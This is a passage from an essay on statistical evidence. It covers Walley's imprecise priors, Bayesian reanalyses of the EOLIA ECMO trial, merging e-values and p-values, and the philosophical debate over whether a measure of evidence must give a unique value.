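An analyst can also update a whole set of priors and report the lowest and highest posterior probability. Robust Bayesians do this with the priors they find plausible. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, instead makes the set so large that the highest posterior probability of a true hypothesis will rarely be low, whatever the parameter value and the stopping rule. The results still depend on the data only through the likelihood, so the method has error guarantees and also satisfies the likelihood principle. Birnbaum had thought this combination impossible.

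One of Walley's sets of priors contains every mixture that gives slightly less than half the weight to a base prior and the rest to any other distribution. With a uniform base prior, the prior probability that θ is at most 1/2 ranges from about 0.25 to 0.75. After seven of eight children become over-reactive, it ranges from 0.004 to 0.23. The upper end falls below 0.05 only if all eight do, a result with a one-sided p-value of 0.004. Walley admits that the method is conservative and has relatively low power.

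The caution helps in cases like the trick deck. Walley describes a similar problem in which the maximised likelihood ratio is 100 against a true null whatever the data are, yet observing them does not change the highest probability of the null.

### Four priors for the EOLIA trial

EOLIA tested early ECMO in 249 patients with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. *Extracorporeal Life Support* reports that 44 of 124 patients in the ECMO group and 57 of 125 in the control group died within 60 days (p = 0.09). *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that the organisers stopped the trial under its futility rules at 75% of planned recruitment, and that 28% of the control patients crossed over to ECMO as a rescue treatment.

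Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the trial with several priors in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*. The trial's designers had aimed to detect a relative risk of 0.67, where the relative risk is the death rate with early ECMO divided by the rate without it.

| Prior | Probability of any benefit | Probability that the relative risk is below 0.67 |
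|---|---|---|
| Minimally informative | 96% | 18% |
| Moderately enthusiastic | 99% | 8% |
| Strongly sceptical | 88% | 0% |
| Based on earlier studies | 99% | 48% |

The sceptical prior carries more information than EOLIA itself, equivalent to a trial of 264 patients that found no difference. With this prior, the probability of some benefit is still 88%. The probability of the large benefit that the designers had hoped for depends much more on the prior and ranges from 0% to 48%.

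A range covers only the priors the analysts include. None of these four priors puts any probability on ECMO making exactly no difference. EOLIA's result is about 1.7 standard errors from no difference, so a normal prior centred on zero effect gives a Bayes factor of at most 1.5 in favour of an effect. Someone who starts with a 50% probability of no difference can therefore end with at most a 60% probability of any effect, good or bad. Readers who doubt that an effect of exactly zero is plausible will find the 88% to 99% range more relevant.

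A health technology assessment, *Efficacy and Safety of Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation in Patients under Mechanical Ventilation*, objects that the reanalysis was unplanned, that its priors were highly flexible and that repeated unplanned analyses can amount to p-hacking. The p-hacking objection seems weak, because Goligher and colleagues published the unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones. But they chose their priors after the trial, so the range lacks the protection of an advance plan.

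### Averaging e-values

Suppose four bettors bet on θ = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with the transplant data. Their e-values are 2.9, 6.3, 10.7 and 12.2, which average 8.0. This average is also an e-value, because each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null, and so does any weighted average of them. A single bettor who put 25 cents on each value of θ would get back about $8.

This works even though all four bets use the same eight children. Multiplying the four e-values would give about 2,400, which is meaningless because the product rule requires independent data or bets placed in sequence. The geometric mean is valid but gives only 7.0, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* notes that it never exceeds the ordinary mean. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever a valid rule that treats all the e-values alike gives a result above 1, the ordinary mean is at least as large. They recommend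 a weighted average when several analysts report e-values from one public data set.

The mean of four e-values is at least a quarter of the largest, so the group never does much worse than its best member. But the result depends on which values of θ are included and how they are weighted. If the group puts 70% of the dollar on θ = 0.6 and 10% on each of the others, the result is 4.9 instead of the 8.0 that equal weights give. If a fifth bettor joins with θ = 0.99, the equal average is 6.9. As in the method of mixtures, the weights amount to a prior over the values of θ.

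### Averaging p-values

The mean of several p-values is generally not a valid p-value. For example, one p-value might be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a second might equal 0.1 minus the first when the first is below 0.1, and equal the first otherwise. Both are valid, but their mean is 0.05 whenever the first is below 0.1, which happens 10% of the time.

Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, explain that doubling the mean restores validity however the p-values depend on each other, and that no smaller factor works in general. The transplant p-values of 0.070 (exact conditional) and 0.035 (exact unconditional) then merge to 0.11, which is higher than either. Other merging rules are valid too:

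| Rule | 0.070 and 0.035 | 0.046, 0.27 and 0.37 (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value times the number of p-values | 0.070 | 0.14 |
| Largest p-value | 0.070 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean times a constant (2.0 for two, 2.5 for three) | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Twice the mean | 0.11 | 0.46 |

So for the transplant data, reporting the larger p-value would be better than averaging. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, multiplying the smallest p-value worked best for nearly independent tests, while the arithmetic and geometric means worked best for very similar ones. They say it is generally unclear which rule will work best in a particular case.

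Analysts can also choose to give more weight to a p-value they consider more important. If one p-value has more than half the weight, multiplying the weighted average by a factor smaller than 2 is enough. The merged p-value is 0.043 with 90% of the weight on 0.035, and 0.074 with 90% on 0.070.

*Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes recovering some of the lost power by comparing the mean p-value with a random threshold instead of half the significance level. For a 5% test, the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.10, so three times out of four it is easier to meet than the fixed threshold of 0.025. But two analysts with the same p-values could reach opposite conclusions because they drew different thresholds.

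### Fixing the choice before seeing the data

All the guarantees for merged values assume that the analysts chose the tests or bets, the merging rule and the weights in advance. Otherwise, an analyst could try different combinations and report the most favourable result.

In the transplant data, suppose an analyst always tests for change in the direction most of the children moved and reports the one-sided p-value. Under the null, that p-value is 0.035 or less 7.0% of the time. Likewise, if a bettor picks the best of the four bets after seeing the data, it averages 1.8 under the null instead of at most 1.

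Bayes factors have the same problem. The blog post *Understanding Bayes* (2016) shows how to "cheat" by looking at the data and then choosing the width of a normal prior that gives the largest Bayes factor. Someone who always does this will never report evidence for the null, because a very narrow prior gives a Bayes factor close to 1.

Planning the analysis in advance prevents this kind of selection, but the plan can still be a poor one. A physician who commits to the alternative θ = 0.99 gets a valid e-value of 2.4 from data that would have given 10.7 with θ = 0.8. The standard Cauchy prior in the Bem dispute was a convention that predated the data, but it still put most of its weight on implausibly large effects.

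Careful analysts can still disagree when they plan ahead. If one physician registers a bet on θ = 0.6 and another registers a bet on θ = 0.9, they will honestly report 2.9 and 12.2. They could split one dollar between the two bets, and an even split would give 7.6. Other splits could give anything from 2.9 to 12.2, so they would have to agree on the split before the first child changed.

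## Whether non-uniqueness discredits a measure of evidence

Suppose the two physicians never agree on how to split their dollar, and the hospital publishes both e-values, 2.9 and 12.2. A reader could fairly object that evidence about the children should depend on what happened to the children, and the same things happened to them in both reports. In premises, the objection is:

1. The data and the hypotheses fix the strength of the evidence.
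2. Measure M gives competent analysts different values for the same data and hypotheses.
3. So M does not measure evidence.

People who hold premise 1 often compare evidence with logic. They argue that opinions don't affect whether premises imply a conclusion, so they shouldn't affect the degree to which data partly imply one. Savage described the view this way in 1954 to reject it, as the philosophers Titelbaum and Kopec recall in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*.

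Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption. Two bathroom scales that show 70 and 72 kilograms for the same person both measure weight, although at least one of them is off. M could likewise be an imprecise measure of something fixed. But we can check a scale against a standard weight, and nobody has a standard unit of evidence to check M against. Anyone who defends M this way still has to explain what would make 2.9 or 12.2 closer to the truth.

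### What else evidence could depend on

Most statisticians would amend premise 1 before accepting it. Likelihoodists hold that evidence is always for one hypothesis over another, so changing the alternative can change its strength. The strength also depends on the model, which here assumes that the eight children are independent and share one θ. Chugg and colleagues connect non-uniqueness with Karl Popper's point that people always interpret data through theories, so there is never only one way to interpret the data.

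These amendments keep premise 1 but lengthen its list of things that determine the evidence. They explain why analysts with different models or alternatives get different numbers, but they don't explain the five p-values for the transplant data, which all share the same table, null, alternative and model.

Subjective Bayesians reject the premise even with the longer list. On their view, each rational person has a prior, and data support a hypothesis for that person if they raise its probability under that prior. The question of how strongly the data support the hypothesis is then incomplete unless we say for whom. Kopec reaches a similar position because he thinks that rational beliefs are the ones that best serve a person's goals as an inquirer, and that people may have different goals.

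### Titelbaum's argument from language

A more radical challenge to premise 1 is that data and hypotheses never determine the strength of evidence, whoever the analyst is. Titelbaum's *Symmetry and Evidential Support* (2011) illustrates the problem with a rule that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap devised to calculate evidential support from the form of sentences.

Take two emeralds, each either green or not. Carnap's rule gives equal probability to "both are green", "exactly one is green" and "neither is green", and then splits the middle third between the two ways it can happen. The probabilities are therefore 1/3 for both green, 1/6 for only the first, 1/6 for only the second and 1/3 for neither. If the first emerald turns out to be green, the probability that the second is green is

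(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3

So the evidence favours "the second is green" over "the second is not green", as most people would expect.

We can also describe the same emeralds with the word "H". The first emerald is H if it is green, and the second is H if it is not green. Anyone can translate between the two vocabularies without losing information. But Carnap's rule gives 1/3 to "both are H", which means that the first is green and the second is not. A third vocabulary treats the emeralds as a single pair and records whether the first is green and whether the two match. Under this vocabulary, the rule gives each of the four possibilities 1/4.

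| Vocabulary | Probability that the second emerald is green, given that the first is |
|---|---|
| "green" | 2/3 |
| "H" | 1/3 |
| "the first is green", "the two match" | 1/2 |

All three rows have the same evidence and hypotheses. They differ only in wording, and that is enough to reverse the conclusion or remove it.

*Not Enough There There* (Titelbaum, 2010) proves that the problem is general, not specific to Carnap's rule. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" illustrates the idea. An object is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or if it is blue and not observed until later. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Suppose the next emerald is observed after that date. One hypothesis is that it will be green, and the other is that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

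If we swap "green" and "grue" everywhere, the evidence stays the same and the two hypotheses change places. A rule that treats the two words alike can't favour either hypothesis, because it would have to favour the other as well. Titelbaum shows how to construct a vocabulary that allows such a swap for any evidence and any two logically independent hypotheses, provided that simple sentences can express them. So any rule that favours one such hypothesis over another must treat some properties specially.

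We also can't learn from the evidence which properties make better categories. To learn that green is a better category than grue, we would need to know which of two hypotheses about categories the evidence favours, and the rule can't determine that until someone has supplied the categories.

Titelbaum prefers to say that evidence favours a hypothesis only relative to something the person brings to it, such as a language or a prior. He also considers whether people might know the special properties without evidence. He can't rule this out, but he notes that judgments about which properties are special have changed. Aristotelian physicists, for example, held that lifeless objects naturally move in straight lines below the Moon and in circles above it, a rule that splits in two much as "grue" does. Another possibility is that evidence does favour one hypothesis but nobody can ever tell which.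 He finds this hard to believe because the astronomers who sided with Copernicus could tell that their evidence favoured a sun-centred system, although some of their basic categories were wrong.

Titelbaum's argument has less force against statistical hypotheses than against hypotheses about emeralds. "θ = 0.8" gives seven of eight a probability of 0.336 in any vocabulary, so the likelihood ratio of 10.7 doesn't depend on the language used. Titelbaum thinks the best objection to his proof is that it covers only simple sentences. He acknowledges that, on some accounts, evidential support arises only where there are, for example, equations with adjustable parameters. He replies that, on such an account, beings that could gain only simple evidence would have no evidence for any prediction, but a statistician could accept that consequence.

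But the choice of model raises the problem again. The hypothesis "θ is 0.8 for these eight children and 0.2 for all later ones" also has a likelihood ratio of 10.7 against θ = 1/2. People ignore it because they expect rates to stay constant, and data from the eight children can't justify that expectation for the ninth. The problem also arises with composite hypotheses. As Edwards warned, the area under the likelihood curve favours "θ is above 1/2" by a factor of 50 on one scale and 127 on another, and the choice of scale is much like the choice between "green" and "H".

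So Titelbaum gives a strong reason to think that the data and hypotheses alone don't determine what the evidence supports. But he does not show that analysts who agree on a model still have any particular choice left to make, and a defence of the five p-values would have to show that.

### One rational response or several

Philosophers have a closely related debate about whether a body of evidence permits only one rational response. Richard Feldman and Roger White defended the claim that it does, which they call the Uniqueness Thesis. Its opponents are called permissivists.

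Titelbaum and Kopec point out that the thesis can be about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition, which attitude the evidence justifies, or which attitude a particular person may take. Many people deny the thesis only in the third sense. Evidence might support a proposition to degree 0.7, and a person who settled on 0.68 could still be rational, because nobody can calculate that precisely. That kind of permissivism doesn't help defend a non-unique measure, because it doesn't contradict premise 1. *In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness* likewise bases uniqueness on an abstract relation of evidential support, regardless of what any particular person can work out.

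To defend M, a permissivist has to deny that support itself has a single value. Titelbaum and Kopec deny this, except in cases such as when the evidence entails or refutes the hypothesis. They think support exists only relative to a method of reasoning, and that several methods can be rational even though they lead to different conclusions.

*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* describes the allegation that permissivism should be the default view, because a single permissive case would establish it, whereas uniqueness has to hold in every case. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield suggested belief in God as a permissive case. Permissivists mostly lose this advantage in the argument about statistical measures. The objector needs premise 1 only for data on which M gives several values, and a permissive case in theology gives little reason to doubt the premise for seven of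 eight children.

One objection to permissivism that bears on measures of evidence is that it makes some disagreements impossible to resolve. Feldman's example is two detectives with the same file, and White's is the members of a jury. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that critics fail to distinguish agreement before people consult each other from agreement afterwards, and that permissivists can account for the latter. In the transplant example, the physicians with uniform and Beta(10, 10) priors get Bayes factors of 3.6 and 1.6. Each can calculate the other's number from the published counts and see why it differs, so even if they still disagree, neither has to suspect the other of a mistake.

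The other objection is that the choice among permitted responses is arbitrary. Feldman argues that once people know about the alternative starting points, "you need a reason to prefer one over the other". Balin (2022) also raises this objection in *A Defense of Impermissivism*, but notes that a version of permissivism based on standards appears to escape it.

How far arbitrariness discredits a measure of evidence depends on a distinction that Jackson and LaFore draw in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*. Some permissivists think only that different people may respond differently to the same evidence, while others think that a single person may have more than one rational response available. The physician with the Beta(10, 10) prior has a reason to report 1.6, because she expected a modest imbalance, and she would be wrong to report 3.6 as her own. But a statistician can get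 0.070 from the exact conditional test or 0.035 from the exact unconditional test without changing any belief about the children. Defending both p-values as correct measures of the evidence requires the second, stronger kind of permissivism.

E-values can fall on either side of this distinction. A bettor who expects θ to be near 0.8 has a reason to report 10.7. Koning's two physicians share all their beliefs but report 10.7 and 20 because they have different uses for the answer, so they would need the stronger kind.

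### Whether the analysts really disagree

Premise 2 fails if the analysts are answering different questions. A likelihoodist would say this of the physicians who bet on 0.6 and 0.9, because each reported the correct likelihood ratio for a different alternative. People who count the prior as part of the hypothesis say the same about Bayes factors computed with different priors. This reply works when the analysts hold the hypotheses they tested. But if both physicians were asking only whether θ is above 1/2, and picked 0.6 and 0.9 because they had to pick a value, they were asking the same question.

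The premise also fails if one option is better by a standard that both analysts accept. For example, anyone who wants only a valid e-value from one fixed sample should prefer the numeraire to universal inference. But such comparisons often have no winner. The bet on 0.6 gives a larger e-value than the bet on 0.9 if six of eight children become over-reactive (1.9 against 1.4), but a smaller one if seven do.

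The premise is also ambiguous about whether a measure is a single method or a family of methods. When Chugg and colleagues compare measures, they give the maximised likelihood ratio full marks for not depending on the analyst, and p-values only partial marks. But the maximised ratio is one specific method for composite hypotheses, while p-values are a whole family. The exact conditional p-value is also a specific method, and everyone who uses it on the transplant data gets 0.070. If we compare families, composite likelihood ratios are no more unique than p-values, as Chugg and colleagues say when they discuss non-uniqueness.

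It is therefore easy to make a measure of evidence unique by imposing a rule. If every journal required the Jeffreys prior, the Bayes factor for the transplant data would always be 3.4, but the facts about the children would be the same. The objection is serious only when the critic asks for a reason to use one way of calculating the evidence over another.

### The parity reply

Chugg and colleagues raise non-uniqueness as one of two broad objections to e-values. They are sympathetic to it, but reply that the situation "is not so different from other measures of evidence". Most problems have several p-values, Bayes factors depend on the prior, and a likelihoodist comparing composite hypotheses must choose among several extensions.

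This is a good answer to a critic who rejects e-values for being non-unique but still uses p-values or Bayes factors. That critic would need to find some other difference between the measures. The reply doesn't answer someone who suspects that none of them measures evidence. That person can accept every comparison in it and conclude that the objection defeats four measures instead of one. The comparison supports e-values only if there is an independent reason to think that p-values or Bayes factors measure evidence. Chugg and colleagues don't claim to have settled that. They aim to add a candidate to the discussion, and they argue for it using the other requirements.

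They also concede that e-value researchers agree less about log-optimality than statisticians in the error-probability tradition do about power. Those statisticians broadly agree that the quality of a p-value used for testing depends on its power, and in sufficiently simple problems one p-value is uniformly most powerful. Log-optimality can be extended to composite alternatives in several ways.

In the transplant data, the best p-value for the one-sided question is 0.035 whether θ is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, but the log-optimal e-values are 2.9, 10.7 and 12.2. All three e-values rank the results in the same order, from zero up to eight, and a p-value uses only that order. An e-value also depends on how much more weight seven gets than six, and the best choice of weights changes with θ. The p-value is unique here because it ignores the sizes of the likelihood ratios, which a likelihoodist would regard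 as the evidence.

The concession also applies only to testing. An analyst who wants a p-value to describe one data set, as Greenland does, may not need the one clear standard.

### How alike the cases are

The parity reply treats several kinds of freedom as one. They differ in ways that matter to a reader of the numbers:

| Measure | What the analyst chooses | What all the options share | How people rank the options | Possible values for seven of eight against θ = 1/2 |
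|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-value | Test statistic and reference set | A limit on false rejections | Power, but often no single winner | 0.031 to 1 |
| Bayes factor | Prior | The role of changing someone's odds | No agreed rule | 0 to 12.6 |
| Composite likelihood ratio | Way of extending the simple ratio | Agreement when both hypotheses are simple | No agreed rule | 3.0 to 12.6 (three extensions) |
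| E-value | Bet | An average of at most 1 under the null | Log-optimality, which some dispute | 0 to 32 |

The last column shows the most extreme values the definitions allow. To get a p-value of 0.031 from the number of over-reactive children, an analyst would have to decide in advance that seven counts more strongly against the null than any other result, including eight. The e-value's limit is the reciprocal, 32, because seven of eight has a probability of 1/32 under the null. An e-value reaches that limit only if it is zero for every other result. The Bayes factor's limit is lower because a prior on θ can't put all the probability on seven. Even the best-fitting θ gives some to six and eight.

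The choices that sensible analysts might make produce a much narrower range. The five published p-values differ by a factor of 2.3. The Bayes factors from the four priors, the bets on 0.6 to 0.9 and the three likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about four within each group. The smaller spread doesn't show that p-values are more stable, because the five versions use nearly the same ranking. The three statistics for the laboratory's 100 measurements gave p-values that differed by a factor of eight.

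Whether the spread crosses the neutral point matters more than how wide it is. For the laboratory data, the Bayes factor favours the alternative under a narrow prior and the null under a wide one, so analysts who choose different priors can find evidence for opposite hypotheses in the same data. P-values and e-values generally can't conflict in this way, because a large p-value or a small e-value need not support the null. Bayes factors can, because they can measure support for the null, a feature many researchers want.

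The measures also differ in whether readers can replace the analyst's choice with their own. Anyone who knows that seven children changed one way and one the other can recalculate the Bayes factor with a different prior. But the p-value changes from 0.008 to 0.051 depending on the physicians' stopping plan, which nobody can recover from those counts. Most readers also will not know which two-sided rule a software package used. The author of an e-value can publish the bet it depends on, but this helps readers less, because a reader who picks a better bet after looking at the data no longer has a valid e-value. A reader who held a prior before the study can still use it afterwards.

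The best argument for treating e-values and p-values more leniently than composite likelihood ratios is that all e-values share one guarantee and all p-values share another. Chugg and colleagues contrast the common logic of e-values with the extensions of the likelihood ratio, which they think "do not sit comfortably together". With eight changers, the maximised ratio averages 4.2 under the null and the normalised ratio averages 1, so the same value has a different meaning for each ratio.

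But two measures with the same guarantee about false alarms aren't necessarily equivalent. Two smoke detectors can have the same false-alarm rate when one responds to smouldering and the other to open flame. If only one goes off, nobody can work out from the shared rate how much smoke there is. Similarly, 2.9 and 12.2 are both legitimate e-values because they share a guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't explain why either should be the strength of the evidence.

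### The ratio that is unique

Premise 2 does not apply to the simple likelihood ratio, which Royall claimed gives a precise and objective measure of the strength of evidence. An analyst can't compute the ratio until somebody has named two simple hypotheses, so the choice that the other measures leave to the analyst is part of the question. If one likelihoodist compares θ = 1/2 with 0.6 and another compares it with 0.9, they also report 2.9 and 12.2, but nobody calls that non-uniqueness because they are answering different questions.

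"θ = 0.9" is a claim about children that a larger study could refute, whereas "rank the results by their distance from four" is not a claim about anything. It is reasonable to require an analyst to say which claims the evidence is about, but less reasonable to require a physician to treat a test statistic as part of what she wants to know.

However, people can use the likelihood ratio to answer very few of their questions. Under Royall's restriction to simple hypotheses, the physicians can't even use it to assess whether change has a preferred direction.

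Uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the number means the same thing everywhere, either. Hacking illustrated his doubts about this in 1972 with an example that Mayo quotes in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*. Soldiers capture an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, and they know that the numbers start at 1. If the enemy made N tanks and each was equally likely to be captured, this number has probability 1/N. The data therefore favour a total of 2176 over a total of 3000 by 3000/2176, or 1.38. The laboratory's 100 measurements favour a mean of 0.383 over a mean of zero by the same 1.38. Hacking was not inclined to say that the support is exactly the same in cases like these. A likelihoodist can reply that Hacking was thinking of belief, or of background knowledge about tanks, but this reply has to assume that equal ratios are equal evidence, which is what Hacking doubted.

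### What a sceptic, a monist and a pluralist can conclude

The sceptic's best argument grants that all these measures are useful and objects only to calling them evidence. A p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least this extreme. A Bayes factor is the factor by which someone with a certain prior should multiply their odds, and an e-value is the payoff of a certain bet. None of these descriptions needs the word "evidence". Using it suggests that the number depends on the data alone, so readers take the e-value of 12.2 as a fact about children, when it also depends on how the bettor chose to bet. On this view, statisticians should keep using the numbers but stop calling them measures of evidence.

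A sceptic has difficulty explaining why the measures agree so well when the data are strong, for example if 35 of 40 children had become over-reactive. The simplest explanation is that such data really are strong evidence and that each measure responds to it. If so, the strength of evidence is real, though non-uniqueness makes it imprecise.

A monist believes that one measure is correct, and can point to the comparison of θ = 0.8 with θ = 1/2, where the likelihood ratio, the Bayes factor and the log-optimal e-value are all 10.7, although three schools with different aims developed them. The monist explains the disagreement elsewhere by saying that "θ is above 1/2" is an incomplete hypothesis, and that asking how strongly the data support it is like asking how far it is to the coast without saying which coast.

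The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the bettor's choice of the logarithm and leaves out the p-value. The monist also has to tell most researchers that their questions are incomplete and so have no answer yet. A monist who tries to complete them with a single correct prior for every problem has to answer Titelbaum's argument, since the data can't supply that prior.

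Pluralists accept several measures and hold that each is relative to something the analyst must state. Similarly, a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and this doesn't discredit speedometers. If evidence works the same way, premise 1 is false as it stands, and "the evidence is 12.2" is incomplete, like a speed given without a frame of reference.

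The comparison works best for Bayes factors and likelihood ratios, where a reader can use the published counts to convert the result to another prior or alternative. It is weaker for p-values. A pluralist can correctly say that 0.070 is relative to results with exactly eight changers and 0.035 is relative to all possible results for the 21 children, but a physician who wants to know about airways has no obvious reason to choose one set of results over the other.
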